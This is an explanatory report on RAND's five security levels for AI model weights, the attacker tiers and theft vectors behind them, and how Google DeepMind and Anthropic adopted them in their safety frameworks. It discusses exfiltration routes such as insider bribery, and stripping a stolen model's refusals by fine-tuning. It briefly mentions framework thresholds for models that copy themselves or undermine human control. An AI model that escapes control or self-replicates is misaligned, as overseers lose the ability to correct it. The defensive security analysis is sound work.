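# How RAND's Security Levels Entered AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

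## Why developers grade the protection of model weights

RAND's security levels are a five-step scale for how well an AI developer protects a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, against theft. RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation in California, published the scale in an interim report in 2023 and a final report in 2024. The scale ranks protection by the attackers a system should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers have since used the scale, or RAND's description of the attackers, in the documents that explain how they will manage severe risks from their models.

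### What a thief gets

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is in effect a very long calculation. Engineers choose the form of the calculation, called the architecture, before training. Training then adjusts the numbers in the calculation, often many billions, until the model's output is good. These numbers are the weights, and a company can store them as a file. In late 2023, the file for Anthropic's model Claude was about a terabyte. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, estimated in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half his working time protecting the file.

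Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from their structure.

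Theft also lets an attacker get around a model's safeguards. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can monitor requests, block some of them and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but it can't do this for a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. Other safeguards are built into the model, which is trained to refuse certain requests. A thief can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples in which it answers those requests. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model refuses less often, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND team, made both points, about monitoring and fine-tuning, in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

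Copying weights out of a developer's systems without permission is called exfiltration. A developer can shut down an abused account but cannot recall a copied file. RAND knew of at least one permanent leak, and perhaps a second, of a model then among the strongest available. It cited press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Developers replace their models often, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that how much this reduces a stolen model's value depends on what the defender fears. In economic competition between countries, a newer model reduces the thief's advantage, though the theft may still save years. A better model released a few months later hardly matters if the fear is that someone will use the stolen one to do something terrible.

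### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas or data

RAND concentrated on weights partly because a security team can more realistically protect them than a developer's other secrets. Much of the training data comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Many people need to know the architecture to do their jobs, and it is simple enough for an engineer to memorize.

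Model weights are large files. At a steady 100 megabits per second, a terabyte takes about 22 hours to leave a network, which gives a defender some chance of noticing. Many employees use the weights, but few need to read them, because researchers can query a model through an interface that doesn't give them the file. Rodriguez and Harris recorded a calculation by Nevo about a company that gives 50 people full access to read the weights. If its chief executive is 98 percent sure that any one of them won't leak, and the risks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. Reducing the number of people with such access lowers the risk more than vetting the same 50 slightly better.

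In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, and found them much harder to contain than weights. The same insight may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of several researchers. The transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, is compact enough that someone could give away its core in a conversation at a party. Insights are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge a competitor needs to train a similar model. RAND therefore wrote a separate five-level scale for insights, which builds on the one for weights.

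Some people in the field doubted that guarding weights was worthwhile. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late", because capable models were already free to download and people knew how to train more. A Stanford policy brief quoted in the same article found little evidence that open models added risk beyond what closed models and older technology already posed. Clinton agreed that the open models of the time were not the main danger. Nevo worried about models that might arrive within about two years and help someone build a biological weapon. So the disagreement was largely about which models deserve heavy protection, and when. RAND excluded models whose weights are not critical to secure, and saw no value in guarding individual copies of a model that its developer has already publicly released.

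### How a safety framework works

If only some models need heavy protection, a developer has to decide which ones, preferably before it has a finished product it is eager to sell. It sets out these decisions in a published document called a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, under the name *Responsible Scaling Policy*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

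The developer first names a dangerous capability, then sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model has enough of that capability to need stronger protection. One threshold in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and sets them by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need for each. METR found explicit thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

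The developer then tests the model. Biologists may write questions about laboratory work and compare the model's answers with those of experts, or the developer may run an uplift trial, which measures how much access to the model helps novices with a task. A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its own policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best. It judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated a model to be low.

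If the model crosses the threshold, the developer applies the protections that its framework assigns to that capability. Some protections cover deployment, or how people use the model through the company's products. These include filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and checks on customers. Other protections secure the weights. METR found deployment measures in all twelve frameworks and weight security in eleven. Deployment measures depend heavily on weight security, since a product's filters don't apply to a stolen copy of the model.

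### Why the last step needs a scale

A hypothetical developer has a model called Kestrel and a safety framework with a threshold for biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can substantially help a science graduate who wants to make a known pathogen. In tests, graduates with access to Kestrel get much further than graduates with only a search engine, so Kestrel has crossed the threshold. The company adds filters to its product. The framework calls for "strong security" for the weights, and the head of security has to work out what that means.

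Suppose a company's safety framework promises "strong security" for the weights of its model, Kestrel. The security team encrypts the file, issues hardware keys to staff and requires a second employee's approval before anyone accesses the weights. An amateur with downloaded hacking tools will probably fail. A criminal group that bribes both employees might succeed, and an intelligence service that knows of software flaws nobody else has discovered has even better odds. The phrase "strong security" is too vague to settle whether the company has kept its promise. A year later, Kestrel's successor crosses a higher threshold because it can help a team of experts design a new pathogen. The framework now calls for "stronger" security, a requirement the company could meet by adding a single safeguard.

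A scale lets the developer assign a definite level of protection to each threshold. If the levels are defined by attackers, Kestrel's weights might have to withstand a professional criminal group, and its successor's weights a state. The security team can then design for that attacker, and an outside tester can imitate it. An official comparing two companies with similar models can also see whether they promise the same protection. Someone still has to judge which level each threshold requires, such as one level for help with a known pathogen and the next level up for help with a new one, because no scale can settle that.

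A developer also cannot avoid that judgement by giving every model the highest protection available. Customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours, which limits how far the company can isolate the computers that hold it. Security also slows research. Clinton told VentureBeat that part of his job was to let researchers move fast while keeping the weights from getting out. Spending heavily to protect a model that can do little harm makes little sense, so developers grade their protection.

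Developers' actual frameworks have the same structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a table that pairs capability thresholds with protections. For models that help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, its recommendations to the industry include precautions against opportunistic theft of weights. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new kinds, the recommended security would probably be close to the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic separates these recommendations from what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do.

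A company could invent its own scale, but RAND wanted a common one. RAND accepted that firms must keep many details of their defences private, yet argued that one security team's peculiar view of the threats could have consequences far beyond the firm. Policymakers and other outsiders therefore needed to understand how much security a given set of measures provides. RAND had safety frameworks in mind when it wrote the scale, and named Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as documents that would work only with such a shared understanding.

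### The documents and their dates

The main texts appeared in under three years. They include RAND's reports, Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that makers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 1.0 |
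| Autumn 2023 | RAND, interim report on securing model weights |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 1.0 |
| 30 May 2024 | RAND, announcement of the final report, *Securing AI Model Weights* |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, policy 2.0 (minor updates in March and May 2025) |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, framework 2.0 |
| July 2025 | European Union, Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
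| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, framework 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, policy 3.0, a complete rewrite |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, framework 3.1 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, policy 3.4 (after 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 in April and May) |
| 20 July 2026 | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, RAND's extension to algorithmic insights |

Anthropic's first policy came out before RAND's interim report, so it cannot have taken its terms from a published RAND text. Google DeepMind's first framework came out thirteen days before RAND's final report, so the interim report was the only published version it could have drawn on. Both companies have also revised their documents repeatedly, and a RAND level that appears in one version may be missing from the next, so any claim that a company "uses" the levels needs a date.

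This history raises three questions. The first is how closely developers adopted RAND's levels, since a company can use RAND's description of the attackers without adopting the measures meant to stop them, or cite a level without promising to reach it. The second is where developers changed a level, left one out or added one. The third is why competing companies, each with its own security staff and secrets, adopted a vocabulary that an outside research organisation had written.

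## RAND's attacker tiers, security levels and lists of measures

A developer can adopt RAND's attacker tiers without its protective measures because RAND worked out the two separately. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's final report, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) sorted attackers into five tiers by their resources. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and, after interviewing security and AI specialists, scored how likely each tier was to succeed at each one. They then defined five security levels, one per tier, and listed protective measures for each level, using the scores as a guide.

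Each security level is a goal defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. For each level, RAND lists the measures it estimates are the minimum needed to reach that goal, and it calls each list a benchmark. A company can adopt a security level as its goal without adopting RAND's list of measures.

### The five tiers and the five levels

RAND's term for a tier is "operational capacity category", or OC. The security levels SL1 to SL5 match OC1 to OC5 one for one.

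| Tier | Attackers | Upper limit of the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts, such as those of many hobbyist hackers | One person with some security expertise, several days, $1,000; no existing infrastructure or access to the target | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts, such as those of many individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000; personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely stop most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
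| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, along with well-resourced terrorists and industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; major attack infrastructure, no access. Insiders have far less money and skill but significant access | SL3: can likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, one year, $10 million; vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | SL4: can likely stop most of these standard operations |
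| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion; state infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these top-priority operations |

The budget limit rises unevenly between tiers, tenfold from OC1 to OC2, then a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Nevo and colleagues describe the tiers as thresholds along a continuum. Attackers differ in money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access, and RAND simplified these differences into a single ranking in which attackers in each tier have every capacity of those in the tiers below.

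The names of the tiers are only examples, and the definitions override them. This matters most for states, because the same intelligence service can be an OC4 attacker for one company and an OC5 attacker for another. RAND estimated that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Jeffrey, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and once worked on security at Anthropic, discussed this difference in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Jeffrey said Level 4 might be enough for a company that China is trying to hack but ranks number 400 on its list of priorities, but expected leading AI companies to be much higher on the list and to need Level 5.

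Insiders are hard to place in a ranking of attackers by resources. A senior researcher who decides to leak a model has little money and no hacking infrastructure, but already has access to material that a criminal gang would spend months trying to reach. RAND put insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the defences only partly overlap. The SL3 list therefore combines the measures against both. SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company can therefore meet SL2 even if its own staff could steal the weights.

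RAND also expressed less confidence in SL5 than in the lower levels. It wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop its attackers, but that a system at SL5 could only plausibly be claimed to do so. The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 cover only "most" of the relevant operations, so a company could meet SL4 and still lose its weights to an ordinary operation by an intelligence agency.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

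RAND defines an attack vector as a method that directly helps an attacker reach and copy the weights. Its list excludes other attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data. Nevo and colleagues included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work. When there was no public evidence that an attack had happened, they accepted the word of several experts. They included a small number of advanced methods that some states use on this basis, and outsiders cannot check those cases.

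The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, hard-to-get access to data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which means working through people. The vectors range from password cracking to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover.

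Each tier has a score from 1 to 5 for each vector. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, for more than 80 percent. The assumed victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus the specific defence the attack is meant to overcome. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain, so the score is not the chance of stealing the model. The score also reflects whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk, which may be why military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5.

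Nevo and colleagues estimated where expert opinion was centred rather than calculating a strict average. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most gave feedback on a minority of the vectors. The team set aside claims that real cases contradicted and held workshops where experts debated the results. Each score describes the actor in the tier who is best at that attack, so for OC3 it might be a gang on one row and an employee on the next. The scores date from 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors, including all five specific to AI, as ones that could change very rapidly.

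### How a score becomes a measure

A measure against a given attack vector enters the lists at the lowest security level whose attacker tier scores above 1 on that vector.

RAND scores the vector "bribes and cooperation" 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Amateurs and lone professionals have at most a 20 percent chance of success, so by the rule neither SL1 nor SL2 needs a measure against bribery. For OC3, the first tier to score above 1, the chance is between 60 and 80 percent, so measures against bribery enter at SL3. The SL3 list includes a programme to detect insider threats, a requirement that several people authorise sensitive actions, and an interface through which staff can use the weights with less risk that anyone copies them. If the developer of the hypothetical Kestrel followed only the SL2 list, it would have logs of what a bribed engineer did but no insider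 programme to catch the engineer beforehand.

Social engineering, by contrast, scores 3 for OC1, so defences against it belong at SL1. Military takeover scores 1 for every tier except OC5, so defences against it belong only at SL5. Applying the rule to all 38 vectors gives the following count.

| Category | Vectors | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
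| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
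| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **38** | **10** | **5** | **14** | **8** | **1** |

SL3 adds more new kinds of attack than any other level, including most of those that work through people. SL5 adds only one, and differs from SL4 mainly in that the attacker is better at methods already on the list. OC5 scores higher than OC4 on 24 of the 38 vectors.

Nevo and colleagues give slightly different figures for how many attacks only states can carry out. They count eight vectors in the text that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and about a dozen in the summary. Nine vectors meet that criterion based on the scores, or eight without military takeover.

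The cutoff is also more lenient than it may seem. RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but that score covers chances of up to 20 percent for a single operation, and RAND notes that the risk grows with the number of attempts. If ten independent attackers each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent. A company that attracts many amateur attackers may therefore want protection against an attack that the rule would let it ignore.

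RAND did not apply the rule strictly. Eavesdropping and wiretaps score 1 for OC2 and 2 for OC3, so the rule would place defences against them at SL3, but encryption of weights in transit is on the SL2 list. Side-channel attacks, which draw information from a machine's physical behaviour, such as the signals it gives off, first score above 1 at OC4. As the rule predicts, the SL4 list has a basic protection against them, and the SL5 list adds more advanced ones. Other measures, such as a bigger security team, do not correspond to any single vector. RAND decided on these through repeated rounds of consultation, which it described as general engagement with expert feedback.

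### What changes from SL2 to SL5

Each list includes everything on the lists below it. A company can meet most of SL1 by sensibly using modern cloud services and standard security products, but RAND considered this level adequate against only the most trivial attackers. The demands grow quickly from SL2 upward.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | On servers only, with monitoring of copies | Central storage, with dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with a hardware limit on output | A completely isolated network, except for production use |
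| Staff | Regular security training | Insider threat programme | Advanced insider programme and occasional integrity tests | Supervision of everyone with physical access |
| Testing | Mandatory external reviews and rewards for reported flaws | Elite outside team that also tests insider threats | Practice attempts to steal the weights | Active search for flaws nobody else has found |
| Outside standard | US guidelines for secure software development | NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent | FedRAMP High | Protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence |
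| Independent security layers | No number given | Two | Four | Eight |

SL2 consists largely of applying standard security practices across the whole company. Weights may not be stored on laptops, staff log in with hardware keys, and someone qualified is always available to respond to an incident. RAND thought the main danger at this level was that the company's policies would fail to cover something, such as one office or one old account.

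At SL3 the company has to assume that the attacker has some access or ability the company doesn't know about. The attacker may be an employee, or may have a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. The company therefore reduces the number of places where an attack could start. It gives fewer people access to the weights, and only through software designed to prevent copying. Security staff watch for unusual activity and plant decoys for intruders. The SL3 list also includes compliance with NIST SP 800-171, a US standard that defence contractors use for sensitive but unclassified information.

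At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. One measure is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it. Another is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Copying a terabyte would take about three months at one megabit per second, compared with 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. The slower connection could still carry more than 100,000 characters of text a second, so a model could keep answering questions. Whether it could answer enough of them depends on how many customers share the connection.

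RAND's list for SL4 also requires a company to give its security team the power to refuse compromises that other parts of the business want, put leak prevention ahead of other organisational goals, and vet investors. The same list includes FedRAMP High, the strictest set of requirements the US government applies to cloud services for unclassified data.

RAND asked for four layers at SL4 because state attackers may have many zero-days and other abilities years ahead of public knowledge. An attacker with secret methods that defeat any three layers would get through both layers at SL3 but would still face one at SL4. This assumes that the layers are independent, since an attacker who steals one password that opens two layers gets through both.

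SL5 requires conditions close to those of a secret government facility. Engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a product. Software and hardware must come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier, and the company must protect executives and others who handle sensitive material. Customers can't use a fully isolated model, so RAND exempted production use from full isolation and called for new hardware to make up for the lost protection.

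A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. An attacker who finds a poorly protected copy of the weights doesn't need to break into a well-protected one. RAND therefore advised companies to put mature versions of one level's controls in place before investing in the next, except where a measure from a higher level takes so long that work on it has to start early.

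### How firmly RAND stands behind the lists

RAND described the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It wanted them to inform security teams' decisions without overriding them, and expected to correct the benchmarks over time. An organisation might reach the same goal slightly differently. Nevo and colleagues thought the lists were useful for spotting companies whose security consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level.

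RAND wanted a common scale, whereas general security frameworks, such as the widely used Cybersecurity Framework from the US standards agency NIST, have moved away from preset levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND found this reasonable when a company is mainly risking its own money, but not when the public also bears the risk. It acknowledged, however, that a prescriptive list can draw attention away from what a particular organisation needs.

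The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting a slightly stricter list and others a slightly looser one. Their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were fundamental. Some thought the SL3 measures were already enough to stop every attacker, which would make much of the SL4 and SL5 lists unnecessary. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would make SL5 impossible to achieve.

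Experts disagreed sharply about two measures at the higher levels. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company allowed only a few tens of people to access them, while others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on output speed, which some considered extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others considered ineffective and very damaging to it. Confidential computing had overwhelming support, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not ready for production.

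The scores behind the higher levels are also the least certain. Nevo and colleagues found that expert opinion varied little on ordinary digital intrusion but a great deal on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and hard-to-get access to data. Six of the eight vectors that enter at SL4 come from those disputed categories. A seventh is specific to AI, an area where experts agreed mainly that they were uncertain.

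RAND suspected that if it had erred, it had underestimated attackers. Many national security experts told the team that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list based on known cases will miss some methods. Estimates based on cost can also mislead, because a zero-day may cost $500,000 to develop but very little to reuse. Most of the analysis also assumes that the thief is a foreign government acting in secret. A company would find it much harder to defend itself against its own government if that government were willing to use its powers against it.

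In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It said companies would probably need help from the national security community, and that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a task force that includes security engineers from AI developers, still treated the level as a goal for 2028 or 2029. The draft left open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government involvement, and whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against a state. It also found that commercial AI chips lacked some of the protections SL5 would need.

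Thiergart and colleagues kept RAND's OC5 attacker almost unchanged, including the 1,000 people and the $1 billion, but wrote their own set of controls. Similarly, when RAND moved from weights to algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues again used five tiers of attacker but wrote a new list of 44 attack vectors and new measures. The measures for insights centre on dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it, and at the top two levels they could include restrictions on remote work and travel. The description of the attacker is easy to reuse for a different asset, but the measures have to change with what the company is protecting.

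### The 2023 interim report

RAND's interim report was about ten pages long, and Jeffrey called it "sort of a teaser" for the full report. According to VentureBeat, the interim version identified 40 attack vectors, two more than the final report.

The five levels seem to have changed little between the interim and final reports. In Jeffrey's account of the interim report, Level 1 stops random attacks by individuals and Level 2 stops opportunistic ones such as ransomware. Level 3 is for fairly well-resourced attackers who are not states, Level 4 for most moderately resourced state attacks, and Level 5 for top states that badly want the weights. The final report has the same sequence, with figures for staff, time and money. It also places insiders, who are absent from Jeffrey's summary, at SL3.

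The bigger difference is in the measures, which the final report describes in detail over 24 pages, more than twice the length of the entire interim report. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, cites the interim report and calls its levels "RAND L3", "L4" and "L5", without the S that RAND later used. When Google DeepMind published the framework, RAND's public description of L4 gave a type of attacker and, at most, an outline of the defences.

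## Google DeepMind's mapping of dangerous capabilities to RAND levels

Google DeepMind had at most an outline of RAND's levels when it wrote its first framework, and it used them only for comparison. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, set out the company's own security levels, numbered 0 to 4, and gave a rough RAND equivalent for levels 1 to 4. It didn't connect these levels to dangerous capabilities. Less than nine months later, the company dropped its own levels and recommended a RAND level for each capability. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026) counted four versions of the framework in 23 months. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026.

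| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security scale | Own ladder: 0 (no RAND equivalent), 1 (about L3), 2 (L3 to L4), 3 (about L4), 4 (about L5) | RAND's levels | RAND's levels | RAND's levels plus SL2+ |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Two thresholds, both biological; no level | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
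| Automated cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations | No level | SL2 | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | No level | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | No level | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Automating AI research | No level | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |
| Acquiring resources and running copies of itself | No level | Threshold dropped | No threshold | No threshold |

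### From the company's own ladder to RAND's levels

The security levels in version 1.0 dealt mostly with which employees could reach the weights. Level 0, the status quo, was ordinary corporate protection such as multi-factor authentication and basic access controls. Level 1 limited access to the most valuable models and required an unforgeable record of each model's origin. At level 2, nobody outside the core research team could access the weights on their own, except where the business needed it. At level 3, the people who still had that access could use it only from hardened workstations that logged their activity. At level 4, staff generally couldn't read the weights, which were protected by confidential computing on dedicated hardware.

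Some text copies of version 1.0 give the equivalent of level 1 as "RAND L3.5", a level RAND doesn't have. The correct level is L3, and the 5 is the number of a footnote citing RAND's interim report.

In version 1.0, Google listed seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) but left matching them with security levels to future plans. The closest it came was in a separate set of levels for deployment protections, one of which included security level 2 to guard against employees misusing a dangerous capability. If a model approached a threshold before its protections were ready, Google said it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise testing, to make sure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. But because no CCL had been matched with a security level, outsiders couldn't tell what security Google would consider appropriate.

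This was a central complaint in Stein-Perlman's (2024) post *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, written the week before the Seoul summit. Stein-Perlman objected that no test result triggered any particular protection, and that some employees could still access the weights on their own at every level except the highest. Stein-Perlman welcomed the RAND equivalents because RAND's work covered far more than employee access, but was surprised that Google put its current security at level 0, having thought level 2 or 3 more likely given the company's reputation.

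A member of the Google DeepMind team replied below the post that the ladder covered only what the company would need to add, and left out many of the measures in RAND's interim report because Google already had them. The employee gave two examples from RAND's Level 3, an insider threat programme and advanced red-teaming, in which specialists imitate a skilled attacker, but admitted not knowing the details personally. Still, the reply suggests that Google's level 0 included some of RAND's Level 3 measures but not others.

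Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced the earlier ladder with RAND's levels, which the company adopted as goals without RAND's lists of measures. In its blog post *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind said it wanted protection in proportion to risk, so that security would not needlessly restrict access and innovation. Matching levels to capabilities would show where the strongest protection was needed. Google recommended each level as the minimum that any developer should apply to a model with the matching capability, and said its own security might exceed it.

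That minimum was SL2 for most capabilities. In version 1.0, the lowest level with a RAND equivalent had matched L3, so the new recommendation for weapons and cyberattacks was below anything Google had described as an improvement on its existing security. Google did not break a promise, since version 1.0 had not promised a level for any capability. But in its first concrete mapping, Google recommended little that a large technology company would not already be doing.

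Google revised the capabilities as well as the levels. It dropped the threshold for models that can acquire resources and run copies of themselves, and moved most of that risk to a new section on models that might undermine human control. It judged SL2 adequate for the remaining risk, that people would misuse such a model. Version 1.0 also had two biological thresholds, one for helping amateurs develop known threats and one for helping experts with doctorates develop new ones. Version 2.0 merged them into a single threshold for all CBRN weapons that covered only help to "a low-resourced actor", leaving no separate threshold for experts. This change matters because Google's argument for SL2 depends on who receives the help.

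### Weapons: the thief and the user

In version 2.0, Google acknowledged that a leak of weights with this capability could be highly damaging, but recommended SL2 because people with few resources are unlikely to be able to steal them. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), Google restated this argument in RAND's terms, saying that the people a model would help most with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of OC3, RAND's tier for crime syndicates and insiders. SL2 is meant to stop most attackers up to OC2, so by this reasoning it is enough to protect against them.

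This reasoning has some merit, because a group that can't make a pathogen without a chatbot's help probably can't run a months-long hacking operation against Google either. Choosing a security level this way also avoids heavy spending on defenses against attackers who have no use for the capability, such as an intelligence service that can hire biologists if it wants a biological weapon.

The argument works only if the thief and the user are the same person, but they may be different people. A crime syndicate could steal the weights and sell them, or demand a ransom and publish them if the company refuses to pay. An employee with a grievance could post them online. In each case, people with almost no resources could get a model that took OC3 abilities to steal. RAND's example of a permanent leak is the Meta model of March 2023, which anyone who finds a public copy can download.

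The risk from each group of thieves is roughly the chance that the group steals the weights, times the chance that a would-be weapon maker then gets them, times the chance that this person succeeds. To use invented numbers, suppose would-be weapon makers have a 1 percent chance of stealing a model in a given year and crime syndicates have a 20 percent chance. If a syndicate would sell or leak the weights after one theft in ten, a weapon maker has a 2 percent chance of getting the model through a syndicate, twice the chance of stealing it directly. The two routes are equally likely if the syndicate passes on the weights after one theft in twenty. Google gave a reason to think direct theft is unlikely, but none to think resale or leaking is rare.

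How much this weakens the case for SL2 depends on who steals the model. A government that steals a model to catch up with a competitor has good reason to keep it to itself, since publishing it would give up the advantage and might arm its own enemies. Criminals sell what they steal, and some insiders leak on principle. So the gap is largest at OC3, the tier SL2 does not cover.

Insiders also weaken the claim that poorly resourced people can't be OC3 thieves. A lone employee who wants to make a weapon may have few resources, but inside access makes that person an OC3 threat. Version 3.0 of Google's framework also made the claim harder to defend by extending the threshold from low-resourced actors to "low to medium resourced actors" while leaving the level at SL2. RAND's description of OC3 includes well-resourced terrorists, and Google did not say where medium resources end.

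### Cyberattacks and manipulation

Version 3.0 recognised that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. Google nevertheless concluded that higher levels of security, which would hinder innovation, were probably not warranted. It argued that theft would do less lasting damage because defenders could use AI to automate their own work and society could adapt.

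The argument is stronger for some victims than for others. One of the two cyber thresholds in version 2.0 was for models that drastically cut the cost of attacking organisations "with a limited security posture". Google noted that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, and that a stolen model would let them do so at scale. It added that cybersecurity might improve as models reached this level. But organisations with weak security have been slow to adopt existing defences, and a small hospital or town council may not adopt new ones much faster. The other threshold concerned attacks on targets such as critical national infrastructure. The operators of these targets have more money for defence, but one successful attack can do severe harm before anyone adapts.

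If the developer gives defenders the model first, they may find and repair flaws before an attacker has the same help. A thief who takes the weights before release removes that head start, so a plan that relies on defenders adapting is partly a reason for stronger weight security.

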